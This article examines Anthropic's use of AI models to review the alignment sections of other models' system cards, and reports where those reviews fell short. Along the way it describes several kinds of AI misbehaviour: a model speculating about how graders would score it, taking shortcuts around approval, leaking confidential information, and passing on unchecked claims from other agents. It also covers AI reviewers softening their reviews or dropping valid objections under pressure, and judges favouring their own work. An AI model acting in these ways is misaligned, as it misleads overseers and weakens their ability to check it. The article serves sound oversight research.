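Mythos Preview called the assessment broadly accurate and candid, but its most important criticism was of a central conclusion. During training, Opus 4.8 had increasingly speculated about how graders would score its answers, which is worrying because a model that focuses on its grader may learn to look successful instead of doing the task. The draft concluded that this speculation hadn't affected the model's outward behaviour. Mythos Preview pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming of the training process, so the absence of bad results was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had a similar gap in its testing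 in 2025, when it released a flattering model without testing for sycophancy.

Anthropic replied that the review was broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements. It didn't say whether it had changed the draft. The published summary of findings still states that the trend did not lead to more unwanted behaviour, without mentioning the missing test. Readers learn of that limitation shortly afterwards, from the review.

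Anthropic has since published similar reviews for at least three more models.

| Model assessed | Reviewer | Main gaps or limits the review named | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Mythos Preview | No specific test for gaming of training | Agreed that better measurements would be ideal |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Mythos Preview | Problems fixed during development; reasons for decisions that made some results worse | Found the tone slightly too positive |
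| Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | Mythos Preview | A habit of taking shortcuts around approval; the full range of areas that got worse | Discussed the intended coverage with the reviewer, which then revised its review |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Mythos 5 | How the model behaves when directing other agents; measurements of confident claims it later withdrew | Planned new tests and measurements |

All four verdicts were favourable, and the useful information is in the objections. The review of the Opus 5 assessment led to the clearest commitments. Mythos 5 reported internal evidence that Opus 5 could pass on claims from other AI agents to users without checking them, which the draft hadn't discussed. It also judged that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic promised to cover multi-agent settings in future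 and develop better measures of overconfidence.

According to the printed review, Anthropic also made revisions in response, but Mythos 5 drafted that sentence as part of its suggested text, and Anthropic's own comment doesn't repeat it. The published section on trial use does list overconfident claims, "often followed by theatrical retractions", first among internal users' complaints, but it gives no figures for them. Without the earlier draft, a reader can't tell how much of this predates the review.

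### How a list of concerns becomes a polite summary

The published reviews are short, and at least one was milder than the concerns behind it. When Mythos Preview reviewed the assessment of Mythos 5, it also gave Anthropic a list of possible concerns. Anthropic said the review's tone seemed slightly warmer than the list merited. It didn't publish the list with the review, so readers can't check which concerns were left out. Similarly, the AI reviewer at the AAAI conference dropped some valid objections when it compiled its final review.

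Mythos Preview also wrote that review as though it were the model under assessment, referring to "my alignment properties". Anthropic pointed out the mistake. The mistake may have biased the review, since the judges that Chae and colleagues tested favoured work labelled as their own. Such a bias might explain the review's warm tone, but this is a guess.

In the Sonnet 5 case, the published review was a second version. In the first, Mythos Preview raised a minor concern that the section didn't mention two areas in which Sonnet 5's messages to suicidal users had got worse. Another concern was that the section gave too little detail about Sonnet 5 leaking confidential information without being asked. A person then briefly discussed the section's intended scope with Mythos Preview, and neither concern appears in the final review.

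Models readily withdraw correct objections under pressure, so the dropped concerns may have been valid. Anthropic disclosed both in a note under the review and gave reasons for dropping them. It had usually treated the first topic as outside this section's scope. On the second, Mythos Preview investigated further and concluded that leaks were no more common overall than with previous models. The second reason is better because somebody could check it. Other authors could also record what the reviewer said before they argued with it.

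Anthropic gives these reviews modest weight. It calls them an experimental source of additional assurance and bases its conclusions on other work, which for Opus 5 included tens of thousands of test conversations and hundreds of transcripts read by experts.

It still isn't clear how much assurance four favourable verdicts should provide, because nobody has published the reviewer's detection rate. Anthropic could estimate it by planting errors, such as deleting a known problem from one copy of a draft and exaggerating a good result in another, and counting how often the reviewer noticed. The internal discussions would supply realistic omissions, which are much harder for a newcomer to invent.

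### Reviewers from the same family

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on LessWrong, objects that Claude models did much of the assessing as well as the reviewing. Opus 4.7 summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts and scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's principles. A variant of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also questioned Opus 4.8 in automated tests. The critique argues that because these models were trained similarly, their agreement may show that they are consistent with each other rather than that the assessment is right.

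Anthropic partly anticipated this in the card. It acknowledged that scores from Opus 4.7 might carry over that model's biases, and tested whether a judge gave better marks to work labelled as Claude's. The critique is right that favouring a label is a different problem from sharing a mistake.

The review of the draft carries a slightly different risk. Comparing a document with a set of Slack messages is fairly well defined, so a model may do it well even if it shares assumptions with the model being assessed. But if Opus 4.7 left a strange behaviour out of its summary of the training transcripts, Anthropic's staff might never have discussed it, and Mythos Preview would have found nothing missing from the draft. Its review can show that the assessment matches what people at Anthropic think, but not whether they missed something.

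The critique acknowledges that outside testing reduces the problem. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests models by having them run simulated businesses, each tested Opus 4.8 independently. Their tests covered less than Anthropic's, and the critique suggests repeating the rest of the assessment with a wider range of judges.

Outside reviewers can also check the assessment itself. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people give it. METR's reviewers had more access than the public, and they noted misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. A reviewer that only compares a draft with the company's own discussions could not find such behaviour unless somebody at the company had already mentioned it.

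This doesn't show that people review better than models, because METR examined a different document about a different model. In a fairer comparison, METR's reviewers and an AI reviewer would get the same draft and the same access, and both would look for problems in the text and in the behaviour of the model it describes. Anthropic could then see which problems only the people found and which ones they missed.
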